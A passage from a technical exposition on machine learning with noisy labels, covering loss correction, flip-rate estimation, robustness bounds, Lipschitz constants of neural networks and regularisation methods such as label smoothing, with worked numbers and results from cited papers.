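The sampling term printed there has no factor for the range of the corrected loss. That range has width 5/3 in the running example, so calculating the bound numerically requires multiplying the last term by 5/3 as well. In the linear example, the complexity falls as 1/√n, so keeping the complexity term at its clean-label size takes 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as much data. This is 2.8 times as much at 20% noise and 100 times as much at 45%.

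The corrected loss can also be awkward to minimise. It stays convex for the squared, logistic and Huber losses, but not for the hinge loss. With the logistic loss it has no lower limit, so a network flexible enough to memorise every noisy label could keep reducing it by growing more confident in those labels. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming a bounded loss, but someone training a large network can't rely on that assumption.

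The same paper offers an alternative that keeps the loss positive by weighting disagreement with the two labels differently. For the apprentice's records, disagreeing with a "sick" record has weight 0.625 and disagreeing with a "healthy" one has weight 0.375, because sick patients are more likely to be recorded as "healthy" than healthy patients are to be recorded as "sick". With these weights, misclassifying a patient of either kind raises the expected loss on the noisy records by exactly 0.325, so the classifier with the lowest expected noisy loss also has the lowest clean error. With plain training, the best classifier diagnoses the disease only when the true probability exceeds 0.45/0.65, about 69%, and more data does not lower that threshold to 50%.

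On synthetic data, both methods reached more than 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. The flip rates were tuned by cross-validation, so a user does not strictly need to know them beforehand.

### General corruptions and the cost of a wrong matrix

With more than two classes, a transition matrix T replaces the two flip rates. It lists the probability of each observed label for each true one. Van Rooyen and Williamson show that a corrected loss exists whenever some matrix undoes T, even if the observed labels are of a different kind from the true ones. This covers data sets in which some labels are missing, and "partial labels", where an annotator lists several candidate classes that include the right one. For a choice among N classifiers, their bound on the expected clean loss is the expected corrected training loss plus

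‖ℓ̃‖∞ √(2 ln N / n),

where ‖ℓ̃‖∞ is the largest absolute value of the corrected loss. For the 0–1 loss with symmetric flips, this is (1 − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ), or 1.33 at 20% noise.

Van Rooyen and Williamson also prove that some of this increase is unavoidable. If the standard lower bound for clean labels is C/√n, the bound for noisy labels is larger by a factor of 1/√(1 − 2ρ) for any learning algorithm. At 20% noise that factor is 1.29, and the corrected loss is within about 3% of it. At 45% noise the factor is 5.5 for the corrected loss and 3.2 for the lower bound, and they do not know which of the two could be improved.

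Their analysis also implies that a buyer of labels should start with the source that has the lowest product of price and ‖ℓ̃‖∞². By this measure, a clean label is worth up to 1.8 times the price of a label with a 20% chance of being wrong, and up to 30 times the price of one with a 45% chance.

All of this assumes that T is correct. If we use an estimate T̂ instead, the corrected loss on any example changes by at most ‖T⁻¹ − T̂⁻¹‖₁ times the largest value of the original loss, where the norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any column. This adds a term to the bound that shrinks with n only if the estimate improves. If the true flip rate is 20% and we assume 19%, the extra term is 0.054. If the true rate is 45% and we assume 44%, it is 1.67, which makes the bound vacuous.

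### Estimating the flip rates

Most estimators rely on anchor points, which are inputs whose true label is certain. Let η(x) be the probability that the true label at x is +1, and η̃(x) the probability that the noisy label is +1. Under class-conditional noise,

η̃(x) = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η(x).

At an anchor point for −1, η(x) is 0, so η̃(x) equals ρ₋. At an anchor point for +1, η̃(x) equals 1 − ρ₊. A learner can therefore fit a model of the noisy labels and estimate the flip rates from its lowest and highest predicted probabilities. In the running example, these probabilities would be 0.2 and 0.8.

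If no input's true class is certain, the estimated flip rate is too high. Suppose the clearest photographs are 99% certain. The highest noisy probability is then 0.794, and the estimated flip rate is 20.6%. With this rate, the flip-rate formula gives a clean error of 2.0% instead of 3%, which makes the model look better than it is. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* also lists an estimator that doesn't need anchor points and a loss function that doesn't need flip rates, but both still assume that the noise depends only on the class. A later section discusses whether the flip rate can be estimated from noisy data alone.

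A small set of expert-checked labels allows a more direct estimate. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, study this for chest X-rays, where software extracts most labels from health records and radiologists verify a few. The checked cases, which have both a noisy and a true label, give the flip rates, and the large noisy set gives η̃(x). Together, these determine which side of the decision boundary an input is on. The method relabels only inputs that are farther from the boundary than a safety margin. It sends some of the others to experts, or gives them labels that it redraws during training. It also lets the flip rates vary with the input.

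If the only aim is to measure a model's error, checked labels are better used to test the model directly than to estimate the flip rate. With 500 checked labels, an estimated flip rate of 20% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, which leads to a standard error of 2.8 points in the clean error calculated from the flip-rate formula. Testing the model directly on the same 500 examples gives a standard error of 0.8 points, provided the model was not trained on them.

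### Guarding against the worst case

*Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, Yi and Wang, 2024) allows for a wrong noise estimate during training. The method first estimates the probability of each possible true label for an example, given the input and the annotators' labels. It then minimises the expected loss under the worst label probabilities within a Wasserstein distance r of that estimate. This distance measures how much probability must move between labels to turn one distribution into another, with each move weighted by c.

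Let V(f) be their upper bound on this worst-case risk, and V̂ₙ(f) its counterpart on the training set. If the loss lies between 0 and M and has Lipschitz constant Λ with respect to the label, then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|V(f) − V̂ₙ(f)| ≤ C₁Λcᵖ/(rᵖ⁻¹√n) + M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where p ≥ 1 is the order of the Wasserstein distance and C₁ is a constant. This holds for a fixed classifier. For the classifier that training selects, a corollary adds a term for the size of the model class and shows that the worst-case risk exceeds the best achievable by an amount of order 1/√n. The theorem does not specify C₁, so nobody can put a number on this bound. It also limits the clean risk only if the true label probabilities really are within r of the estimate.

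The crude allowance is the special case in which the noisy labels themselves are the estimate, p and c are both 1, and the adversary can change 20% of the label probability on average. The worst-case 0–1 risk is then 0.218 + 0.2 = 0.418. A better estimate of the true labels would justify a smaller r, and therefore a smaller allowance.

The method does well in practice. Guo and colleagues simulated five annotators for each CIFAR-10 image, with error rates that depended on the image and averaged about 50%. Their method reached 86.6% test accuracy, compared with 69.7% for ordinary training on the majority vote and 88.6% for training on clean labels. At an average error rate of 20%, their method reached 88.1% and majority-vote training reached 80.9%. The method also trains only on examples where one label is clearly more probable than the runner-up, so some of the improvement may not come from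 the worst-case objective.

### The case for ignoring the noise

Correction needs information that a learner often lacks, and when the noise depends on the input, ignoring it may be nearly the best option. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* shows that if the two flip rates add up to at most s at every input, training on noisy instead of clean labels raises the clean risk by at most 3Cs plus a sampling term, where C is the most that a label flip can change the loss. In the running example, s = 0.4 and C = 1, so the bound is 1.2, which is vacuous. The lower bound is more informative. For the 0–1 loss, every method has a worst-case error proportional to the average noise rate, even if anchor points exist and few inputs are close to the decision boundary.

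Zhu and colleagues, in the label-noise paper with the subtitle *Ignorance Is Bliss*, make this more precise with a quantity called relative signal strength. At an input x, take the class with the highest noisy probability and measure its lead over class j. Divide this by the lead over class j of the class with the highest clean probability. The relative signal strength is the smallest such ratio over all j:

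S(x) = min over j of [maxᵢ η̃ᵢ(x) − η̃ⱼ(x)] / [maxᵢ ηᵢ(x) − ηⱼ(x)].

For the two three-class inputs described earlier, S(x) is 0.3 where the right class is still the most likely noisy label, and 0 where the noisy label is always wrong. With two classes, S(x) is (η̃(x) − ½)/(η(x) − ½), or 0 if that ratio is negative. Symmetric flips shrink every lead by the same factor, so in the running example S(x) is 1 − 2ρ = 0.6 everywhere.

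Signal strength converts noisy error into clean error. Let R* and R̃* be the lowest achievable clean and noisy risks. Where S(x) exceeds some level κ, a classifier's excess clean risk is at most 1/κ times its excess noisy risk. Elsewhere the excess is at most 1. If a share ε of inputs has signal strength κ or less, then

R(f) − R* ≤ ε + (1/κ)(R̃(f) − R̃*).

If a perfect classifier exists in the running example, R* = 0 and R̃* = 0.2. Taking κ just below 0.6 makes ε zero, and the right-hand side is 0.018/0.6 = 0.03. The flip-rate formula is thus the case of constant signal strength.

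Zhu and colleagues then prove two bounds for K classes. If the model class contains the best classifier for the noisy labels, a learner that simply minimises the 0–1 error on those labels has an expected excess risk of at most ε plus a term of order (1/κ)√(V/n), up to logarithmic factors, where V measures the complexity of the model class. Every learner has an expected excess risk of at least ε(K − 1)/K plus a term of order (1/κ)√(1/n) on some problem with the same ε and κ. The first terms of the two bounds nearly match when there are ten classes but differ by a factor of two when there are two, and the lower bound does not include V.

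The lower bound applies to a learner that knows nothing more about the noise, but extra knowledge can make a difference. In the apprentice's records, patients whose true probability of disease is between 50% and 69% have zero signal strength, because they are more likely to be recorded as healthy than as diseased. Plain training misclassifies them however much data it gets, but a learner that knows the two flip rates can classify them correctly.

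Ignoring the noise does not reduce accuracy, given enough data, if every input keeps the same most probable label. When the true label is always certain, this requires only that the correct label remain the most common one at each input. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, almost 90% of labels can be wrong. In a test on handwritten digits, a small network's accuracy fell only from 99.0% with clean labels to 96.6% with 70% wrong labels, but dropped to 9.1% with 90% wrong labels. If some true labels are uncertain, only symmetric noise is harmless for every possible distribution.

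### Pretrained features and human labels

These results do not help with ordinary deep learning, because V is enormous for a network that can memorise its training set. Zhu and colleagues therefore take features from a network trained without the noisy labels, and fit only a linear classifier to those labels. With features from DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 99.25% with clean labels, 99.23% with 20% symmetric noise and 99.11% with 50%. Accuracy fell further when the noise depended on the image, to 93.4% with 40% of labels wrong and 74.7% with 50%.

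CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N are a more realistic test because their wrong labels come from human annotators. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, called "Worst", 40.2% of labels are wrong. The table compares the linear classifier with ProMix, a method designed for noisy labels that led the public ranking on this version.

| Method | CIFAR-10N Worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on DINOv2 features, noise ignored | 95.71% | 83.17% |
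| Same features, sigmoid loss | 96.66% | 82.03% |
| Same features, regulariser from *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization* | 97.19% | 83.95% |
| ProMix | 96.34% | 73.79% |
| Linear classifier on features learned from CIFAR images alone, noise ignored | 87.84% | 57.95% |

Training that ignored the noise beat ProMix by more than nine points on CIFAR-100N, and also won on the four milder versions of CIFAR-10N. But much of that advantage comes from DINOv2. With features learned from unlabelled CIFAR images alone, the same procedure did worse than all four specialised methods in the comparison. Comparing methods that use the same features is a fairer test of noise correction, and in that comparison correction makes a modest difference. The sigmoid loss, which limits the influence of any one label, gained about one point on CIFAR-10N Worst and lost about one on CIFAR-100N. *Conformal Margin Risk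 Minimization*, published in 2026, adds a term that concentrates training on examples whose given label the model already favours. The term removed about a third of the remaining errors on Worst.

The features also have to stay frozen. When Zhu and colleagues trained the whole network on the Worst labels, accuracy with a smaller version of DINOv2 fell from 91.1% to 67.4%, although the same step improved accuracy when the labels were clean. Wrong labels also hurt networks trained from scratch. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), an eight-layer network reached 61.8% on Worst with ordinary cross-entropy and 82.0% with a loss that tolerates wrong labels. Handling the noise therefore adds 20 points of accuracy for a network that can memorise its labels, compared with one or two for a linear classifier on good features.

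Frozen features offer less protection on harder tasks. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tested DINOv2 features on ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion images. Flipping 20% of the labels symmetrically reduced a linear classifier's score from 62.2 to 47.2. A method that trains further classifiers only on examples whose given label matches the linear classifier's prediction scored 58.4. It also beat the linear classifier by 3.8 points with clean labels, so roughly seven of its eleven points of advantage come from handling the noise. The theory predicts that symmetric flips do no lasting harm to plain accuracy, because they leave the most probable label unchanged, but it assumes unlimited data and an unweighted error rate. This experiment had about 18,000 training images and weighted the loss by class.

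## Measuring and controlling the Lipschitz term

Correcting for wrong labels does not address damaged inputs, which add the Lipschitz term λLΔ to the bound. Calculating this term requires a value for L. For a linear model, L is the length of the weight vector, but for a deep network, computing L exactly is NP-hard, so in practice people use an upper bound or a lower estimate.

### Upper bounds and lower estimates

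A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W has a Lipschitz constant equal to the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, has a constant of 1. The constant of a composition is at most the product of its parts' constants, so the product U of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on L. Ten layers of norm 2 give U = 1,024, while ten layers of norm 1.1 give about 2.6.

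U can be far larger than L, because the direction that one layer stretches most may not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Both have spectral norm 2, so U = 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so L = 1.

The lower estimate of L is the length of the largest input gradient at any of the available data points. For a model with several outputs, it is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives. L is the largest such value over all possible inputs, so the largest value over a finite set of them cannot exceed it.

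The bound needs the upper value because its derivation compares the network's scores at a clean input and at the corrupted version, so the slope has to stay below L along the whole line between them. In the earlier sensor-fault example, L = 5 and Δ = 0.02 gave a Lipschitz term of 0.1. If 5 were only the largest gradient at the training points, and the slope reached 50 between them, the true effect of the corruption could be as high as 1. When no input has moved by more than r, a proven limit on the gradient within distance r of every training input is also enough. Such limits take a lot of computation, so they are mostly limited to small networks and data sets.

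Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured both quantities. They trained a small network to 100% training accuracy on a toy problem with three overlapping classes in the plane. The largest gradient was 136 at the training points and 144 over a million points covering the input square, while U was 389. The lower estimate of 136 was close to 144 because the network is steepest near its decision boundary, where some of the training points lie.

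The gap is much larger in deep networks. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, trained on ImageNet, the two values were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. U was around 10²⁷ even before training. With λ = 1 and Δ = 0.02, that gives a Lipschitz term of 2 × 10²⁵. Transformers have no upper bound of this kind, because their attention layers multiply parts of the input together, so the slope grows without limit as the input grows.

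Khromov and Singh argue that the lower estimate is close to the truth for realistic inputs. They took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms for a smaller network, ResNet18, and evaluated a million mixtures of them. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. This makes the lower estimate a reasonable description of how the network behaves near its data. But it can't serve as L in a proof, because mixtures of known images cover very little of the input space. Computing the estimate on all 1.2 million training images also takes nearly as much computation as training the network once.

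Some papers report an average gradient norm instead of the maximum. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman, 2023) calls the root-mean-square gradient norm over the training set the "empirical Lipschitz constant". This is even lower than the largest gradient norm, and using it as L in λLΔ gives a number that is too small.

### Dividing by the margin

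Training usually makes a network steeper. In one of Khromov and Singh's small networks, the largest gradient grew 63-fold and U grew 66-fold during training. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 1,766 epochs, and U was still rising at the end. Some of this growth is harmless, because only the ratio L/γ affects the bound. Larger scores continue to lower the cross-entropy after the network has fitted every label, and they increase the margins as well as L.

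Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound that contains this ratio explicitly. Let R̂_γ be the share of training examples on which the correct class fails to beat every other class by more than γ, and let B be the root-mean-square length of the inputs. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

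error on new data ≤ R̂_γ + U·B·T/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n).

The bound holds for all margins and all weights at once, so nobody has to fix a grid of Lipschitz constants before training. The extra factor T depends on how the weights are spread within each layer:

T = (Σᵢ (aᵢ/uᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2),

where uᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i, and aᵢ adds up the lengths of the weight vectors of its neurons. Both theory and practice allow aᵢ to measure the change from some reference weights, such as the initial ones, provided they do not depend on the data.

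T can be large. In a network with ten layers of 100 neurons each, where every weight matrix only rotates its input, each uᵢ is 1 and each aᵢ is 100, so U = 1 and T is about 3,160. With 50,000 examples, the middle term is about 14B/γ. The network's scores can't exceed B, so neither can the margin γ. The middle term is therefore at least about 14, which makes the bound vacuous. Even with γ = B, bringing this term down to 1 would take about ten million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

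The theorem assumes that training and new data come from the same distribution. When labels are corrupted, the theorem's middle term can replace 2λℜₙ(F) in the three-term bound, but the allowance α is still necessary.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with true labels and again with random ones. The network trained on random labels had the larger Lipschitz product, and during training the product rose along with the gap between test and training error. Dividing the product by the margin removed most of its growth across epochs. After they scaled the margins by the weight norms and input lengths, the network trained on random labels had clearly smaller margins than the one trained on true labels, although the two had similar training error.

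### Why the constant in the weights cannot detect wrong labels

Stability bounds instead use the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the weights, written G here. If training on two data sets that differ in a single example produces similar weights, that example had little influence, and the model's average loss on new data can't be much higher than on the training set.

For a convex loss and small enough steps, the calculation is short. With step size η, each step that uses the changed example moves the two runs apart by at most 2ηG, and the other steps never push them further apart. Over T₀ steps, an average example comes up T₀/n times, so the final weights differ by at most 2ηGT₀/n on average. Multiplying by G converts this into a difference in loss:

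expected generalisation gap ≤ 2ηG²T₀/n.

The labels do not appear in this formula. For the linear model introduced earlier, G is 10, the greatest input length. One pass over 50,000 examples with η = 0.001 gives a bound of 0.2, and ten passes give 2. These bounds are the same for true labels, 20% flipped labels and completely random labels, although the actual generalisation gaps are very different.

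The same difficulty arises in deep networks. For training algorithms that add random noise to each step, *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* replaces G with the variance of the gradients computed during training. The bound was lower for networks trained on true labels than on corrupted labels, even when both fitted the training set perfectly. The paper acknowledges that its numerical values may be vacuous.

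### The law of robustness

If wrong labels make a network steeper, how much steeper must it become? Bubeck and Sellke answered this in 2021 with a result that they call the law of robustness. As Wu and colleagues restate it, the law concerns n training examples with d input features, labels between −1 and 1, and a class of models with p adjustable weights. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known. With high probability, every model in the class whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε has

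L ≥ c·ε·√(nd/p),

where c is a constant that the simple statement leaves unspecified. The weights may grow only polynomially with n and d, and the model's output must depend on them in a Lipschitz way.

The law also requires isoperimetry, which means that any L-Lipschitz function of the input is nearly constant over most of the distribution, with typical deviations of about L/√d. High-dimensional Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property.

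A rough argument explains each factor. A function chosen in advance can bring its training error ε below the noise level only if the average product of its outputs and the random label errors is of order ε. Under isoperimetry, the outputs vary by only about L/√d, so the average product over n examples is typically about L/√(nd) and reaches ε with probability about exp(−ε²nd/L²). A class with p weights contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to succeed only if p is at least of order ε²nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

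In the running example, labels of −1 and 1 with 20% flips have a variance of 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64. A network that interpolates has zero training error, so ε = 0.64. Suppose the inputs are photographs with d = 3,072 features, the size used in CIFAR-10, rescaled to length 1. Then ε√(nd/p) is about 7.9 with a million weights and about 0.8 with 100 million. Two unrelated inputs of length 1 are about 1.4 apart, so giving them opposite labels already requires a slope of about 1.4. If c were 1, the law would require the smaller network to be more than five times as steep as that, but it would place no real restriction on the larger one.

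Photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry. The earlier lower bound by Wu and colleagues, of order ε√(n/p), doesn't need isoperimetry, but it lacks the factor √d, so the value of 7.9 in the example falls to 0.14. They infer that order n weights might be enough for a smooth fit, whereas the original law requires order nd, and point out that a model with a million weights can robustly fit CIFAR-10. But a lower bound on L can only rule out some smooth fits. It can't show that one exists. The bound may be weaker only because its assumptions are weaker.

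Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order εn^(1/d) on the Lipschitz constant, which applies to any model, however many weights it has. The bound is restrictive only when there are few features. For n = 50,000, n^(1/d) is 224 with two features, about 3 with ten and 1.004 with 3,072. So extra weights can't make noisy labels easy to fit smoothly when there are two features, but this bound doesn't rule out a smooth fit for photographs.

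All these results use the squared loss. *Does Order Matter*, published in 2026, cites an extension to a broader family that includes common classification losses, and then connects the law to generalisation under perturbed inputs. Suppose an adversary may move each input by up to r. If the ordinary mean squared training error is E, the error under attack on the training set is at most (√E + Lr)², because each output moves by at most Lr. On new noisy data, the error under attack is at least σ². The gap between them is therefore at least

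σ² − (√E + Lr)².

For an interpolating network with L = 7.9 and r = 0.05, the gap is 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48, so a low error under attack on noisy training data is no evidence of a low error on new noisy data. The paper uses this gap in a Rademacher bound and again gets a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d), so allowing perturbed inputs does not change the order. If the analysis considers only functions with a small loss, the lower bound does depend on r.

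### A constant that falls as label noise rises

An experiment by Luo appears to contradict the law. Luo trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after replacing some of the labels with random ones. The Lipschitz constant fell steadily as the share of random labels rose from 0 to 1.

The experiment measured U, the product of the spectral norms. A fall in U does not prove that L fell, but L can never exceed U, so a network that fitted very noisy labels with a small enough U would contradict the law. The law applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level, but Luo's account of this experiment gives neither the training error nor the number of epochs. The network had enough capacity to memorise its labels, with about 536,000 weights for 60,000 images, but its size alone doesn't show that it memorised them.

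Luo's explanation of the result suggests that it did not. The analysis assumes that randomly labelled examples contribute nothing to the average gradient, because their pulls in different directions cancel. If a share c of the labels is random, the predicted value of U after training is approximately

U₀ · A^(1−c) · D^((1−c)²),

where U₀ is the value at the start, A is the growth that the average gradient would cause with clean labels, and D is the growth that the randomness of the training batches would cause. When every label is random, c = 1 and the formula predicts no growth at all. Cancellation is a good description of early training. It fails once a network starts memorising, since it then has to respond differently to each wrongly labelled image.

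The running example shows why U should fall in a network that has not memorised the noisy labels. With 20% flips and the squared loss, the best prediction of a noisy label is its average, which is 0.6 when the true label is 1 and −0.6 when it is −1. A network that learns these averages needs only 60% of the slope of one that outputs 1 and −1. Its mean squared training error is about 0.64, the noise level, so the law does not apply.

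Experiments that vary the size of the network support this reading. Khromov and Singh predicted that the Lipschitz constant would rise with label noise until the noise exceeded the network's capacity to fit it, and then fall. In the extreme case, a small network trained on purely random labels does best by ignoring the input, which gives L = 0. They trained convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the labels shuffled. As they increased the noise, the largest gradient rose and then fell, and the fall began at higher noise levels in wider networks. Very wide networks also fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones, as the factor 1/√p in the law suggests.

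Gamba and colleagues found a similar pattern with up to 20% of the labels perturbed. As they widened their networks, the average gradient and U both rose to a peak near the smallest width that could fit every training label, then fell. The test error rose and fell with them.

So the law and the MNIST result do not conflict on the available evidence. When the constant falls on noisy data, comparing the training error with the noise level shows which case applies. Replacing every MNIST label with a random digit makes 90% of them wrong, so a training error well below 90% would mean that the network had begun to memorise.

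### Constraints and penalties

The most direct way to control L is to fix it in the architecture. An orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects its input, has spectral norm 1. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to keep weight matrices orthogonal during training, including the Cayley transform, which turns any matrix A with Aᵀ = −A into the orthogonal matrix (I + A/2)(I − A/2)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Training can then adjust A freely. If every layer is orthogonal and the activations are ReLUs, then U = 1 and the Lipschitz term is at most Δ/γ. Such networks help certify resistance to perturbed inputs, but they can't give opposite labels to two inputs a distance r apart with a margin above r/2.

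A penalty is easier to add to an existing network. The usual Jacobian penalty minimises

average loss + κ · average of ‖J(xᵢ)‖,

where J(xᵢ) is the Jacobian at training input i and κ sets the strength. The norm is usually the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. This lowers the slope at the training points but gives no guarantee elsewhere, so the upper bound still has to come from U or another method.

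The target of a soft penalty also cannot be used as the Lipschitz constant in the bound, because the trained network may exceed it. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalises pairs of nearby inputs on which the slope exceeds a chosen target. At the paper's adopted settings, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded the target. The network nearly satisfied the constraint at the start of training, but reducing the classification loss then spread the classes apart and made the network steeper. A lower target led to a larger violation at the end of training, while a high target left the penalty inactive.

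Lowering L can also do harm, since a smoother network may fail to fit correct labels. The bound can improve even when the fit gets much worse. In the linear model with L = 5, B = 10 and γ = 1, the complexity term is 0.447. Halving L reduces it by 0.22, so the bound improves even if the average margin loss on the training set rises by 20 percentage points. Choosing κ by minimising the bound would therefore probably lead to far too much regularisation, and accuracy on held-out data is a safer guide.

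### Regularising noisy examples more strongly

When noise varies across the data, a uniform penalty is either too weak for the noisy parts or too strong for the clean ones. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Heteroskedastic and Imbalanced Deep Learning with Adaptive Regularization*, derive a better allocation for a problem with one input feature. They minimise the asymptotic squared error of a smoothed classifier and find, after some simplifications, that the penalty on example i should be proportional to

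I(xᵢ)^(3/5) / q(xᵢ)^(2/5),

where I(x) is the variance of the label at x and q(x) is the density of examples there. Using the error rate as a stand-in for I, a group with 40% errors should get about nine times the penalty of an equally common group with 1% errors. A group with a tenth as many examples should get 2.5 times the penalty.

For deep networks, the method first trains an ordinary model on part of the data. The model's error on each class in the remaining data is used to estimate I, and the size of each class is used to estimate q. A second round of training applies the weighted penalty to the derivatives of the loss with respect to every hidden layer. The exponents come from the one-dimensional theory and are unproven for deep networks, but Cao and colleagues report that the results depend little on the exact formula, as long as noisier and rarer examples get a larger penalty.

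In their main test on CIFAR-10, they swapped 40% of the labels between cats and dogs, and between trucks and cars, and left the other six classes clean. On CIFAR-100, they corrupted 40% of the labels in ten vehicle classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Penalty | CIFAR-10, noisy classes | CIFAR-10, clean classes | CIFAR-100, noisy classes | CIFAR-100, clean classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
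| None | 68.6 | 93.6 | 65.3 | 67.8 |
| Uniform, strong | 77.5 | 92.3 | 69.3 | 66.6 |
| Uniform, tuned | 75.3 | 94.1 | 68.5 | 68.6 |
| Adapted to noise | 80.7 | 94.5 | 74.2 | 69.3 |

The strong uniform penalty gained nine points on the noisy CIFAR-10 classes but lost more than a point on the clean ones. The tuned uniform penalty avoided that loss but gained less on the noisy classes. The adaptive penalty did better on both sets of classes. The difference was larger when the noisy classes were also ten times rarer than the others. The tuned uniform penalty then gained one point on the noisy classes and lost 2.3 on the clean ones, whereas the adaptive penalty gained 10.6 and lost 0.1.

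Cao and colleagues also measured underfitting on a 50-class subset of WebVision, a set of web images with naturally noisy labels. As they strengthened the uniform penalty, training accuracy fell from 69.0% to 63.4%, while validation accuracy rose from 59.4% to 65.8% and then slipped to 65.0%. Some of the drop in training accuracy must come from wrong labels that the network no longer memorised. But the adaptive penalty reached 69.2% validation accuracy with 69.1% training accuracy, so much of the drop under the uniform penalty was avoidable.

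### Label smoothing

Jacobian penalties are slow because training has to differentiate a derivative. Label smoothing needs much less computation. It takes a share s of the label's weight, which would otherwise all be on one class, and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With two classes and s = 0.1, the target for the labelled class is 0.95, and the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by ln 19, or about 2.9. Without smoothing, minimising cross-entropy would push that difference towards infinity.

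Ko, Yi and Yun (2022), in *A Gift from Label Smoothing*, argue that this acts as a Lipschitz penalty. Smoothing is equivalent to adding a multiple of

Ω = K·ln(Σₖ exp(fₖ)) − Σₖ fₖ

to the ordinary loss, where fₖ is the score for class k. Ω is smallest when all the scores are equal. Ko and colleagues treat the network as a feature extractor followed by a fixed linear classifier, and show that features of zero minimise Ω. A second theorem states that if the features are zero at every training point, and their gradients are themselves Lipschitz, then the Jacobian at those points tends to zero as the training set grows.

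The theorems describe what Ω would do alone, but the ordinary loss prevents the features from all becoming zero, since the network would then ignore its input. A measurement on ResNet34 provides better evidence: the norms of both the features and the Jacobian shrank towards zero as s increased. Even this does not establish that the Lipschitz term is smaller, because the bound depends on L/γ, and smoothing also shrinks the scores and therefore the margins.

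Label smoothing also helps to explain the MNIST experiment. Replacing a share s of the labels at random makes the average target at each input exactly the smoothed label. A network that responds only to these averages therefore trains as if on smoothed labels, and its Lipschitz constant should fall as the noise rises. Smoothing labels that are already noisy can flatten the predictions too much, and Ko and colleagues cite work in which the benefits of smoothing disappear at high noise levels.

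The paper's method, ALASCA, makes two changes to avoid this. It smooths each label in proportion to the network's uncertainty about it, so suspect labels get more smoothing. It also applies the smoothing to small extra classifiers attached to intermediate layers, so the main classifier can still make confident predictions. The table gives test accuracy in per cent with symmetric noise.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 50% |
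|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.0 | 78.2 | 53.8 | 42.5 |
| With ALASCA | 92.2 | 88.0 | 70.3 | 59.7 |

The extra classifiers also vote on the final prediction, so smoothness may not account for the whole improvement. In a separate comparison, adaptive smoothing reduced the Jacobian norm whether Ko and colleagues applied it to the main classifier or to the extra ones, but accuracy was higher when they applied it to the extra ones. Adaptive smoothing and uniform smoothing with s = 0.3 gave similar average Jacobian norms, but the adaptive version produced smaller norms on wrongly labelled examples and larger ones on clean examples. A single Lipschitz constant for the whole network doesn't capture this difference.

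## Why the clean term cannot be minimised directly, and what training minimises instead

A training algorithm cannot minimise the clean term, R(f) − Rₙ(f), directly because it has no access to the clean labels, more than one clean distribution could have produced the noisy data, and fitting the noisy labels more closely can increase the clean term. Methods for noisy data therefore minimise a substitute, and each method relies on an assumption that links its substitute to the clean risk.

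### No gradient to follow

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss at each example, which depends on the label. For the logistic loss, the derivative with respect to the score is −y/(1 + exp(y·f(x))). At a score of zero, this is −½ for a positive label and +½ for a negative one, so a wrong label pushes the score in the wrong direction. In the running example, 10,000 of the 50,000 derivatives have the wrong sign, and there is no way to identify them during training.

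A learner that knows the flip rates can use the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues to get an unbiased estimate of the gradient of Rₙ(f). But the clean term also contains R(f), an average over inputs that the learner has never seen. Even with perfect labels, the clean term would be the ordinary generalisation gap, which people measure on held-out data because they can't minimise it directly.

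### Two clean truths behind the same noisy data

Suppose the noisy label at some input is positive 45% of the time. If there is no noise, the clean label is also positive with probability 0.45, so the best prediction is "negative". If instead 40% of positive labels were flipped and no negative ones were, a positive label stays positive with probability 0.6. The clean probability is then 0.45/0.6 = 0.75, and the best prediction is "positive".

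Both explanations predict the same noisy labels at this input, so collecting more of them cannot show which explanation is true. Answering "negative" is wrong 75% of the time if the second explanation is true, and answering "positive" is wrong 55% of the time if the first is true. A cautious learner might choose "positive" to avoid the higher error rate, but the data do not show which answer is right more often.

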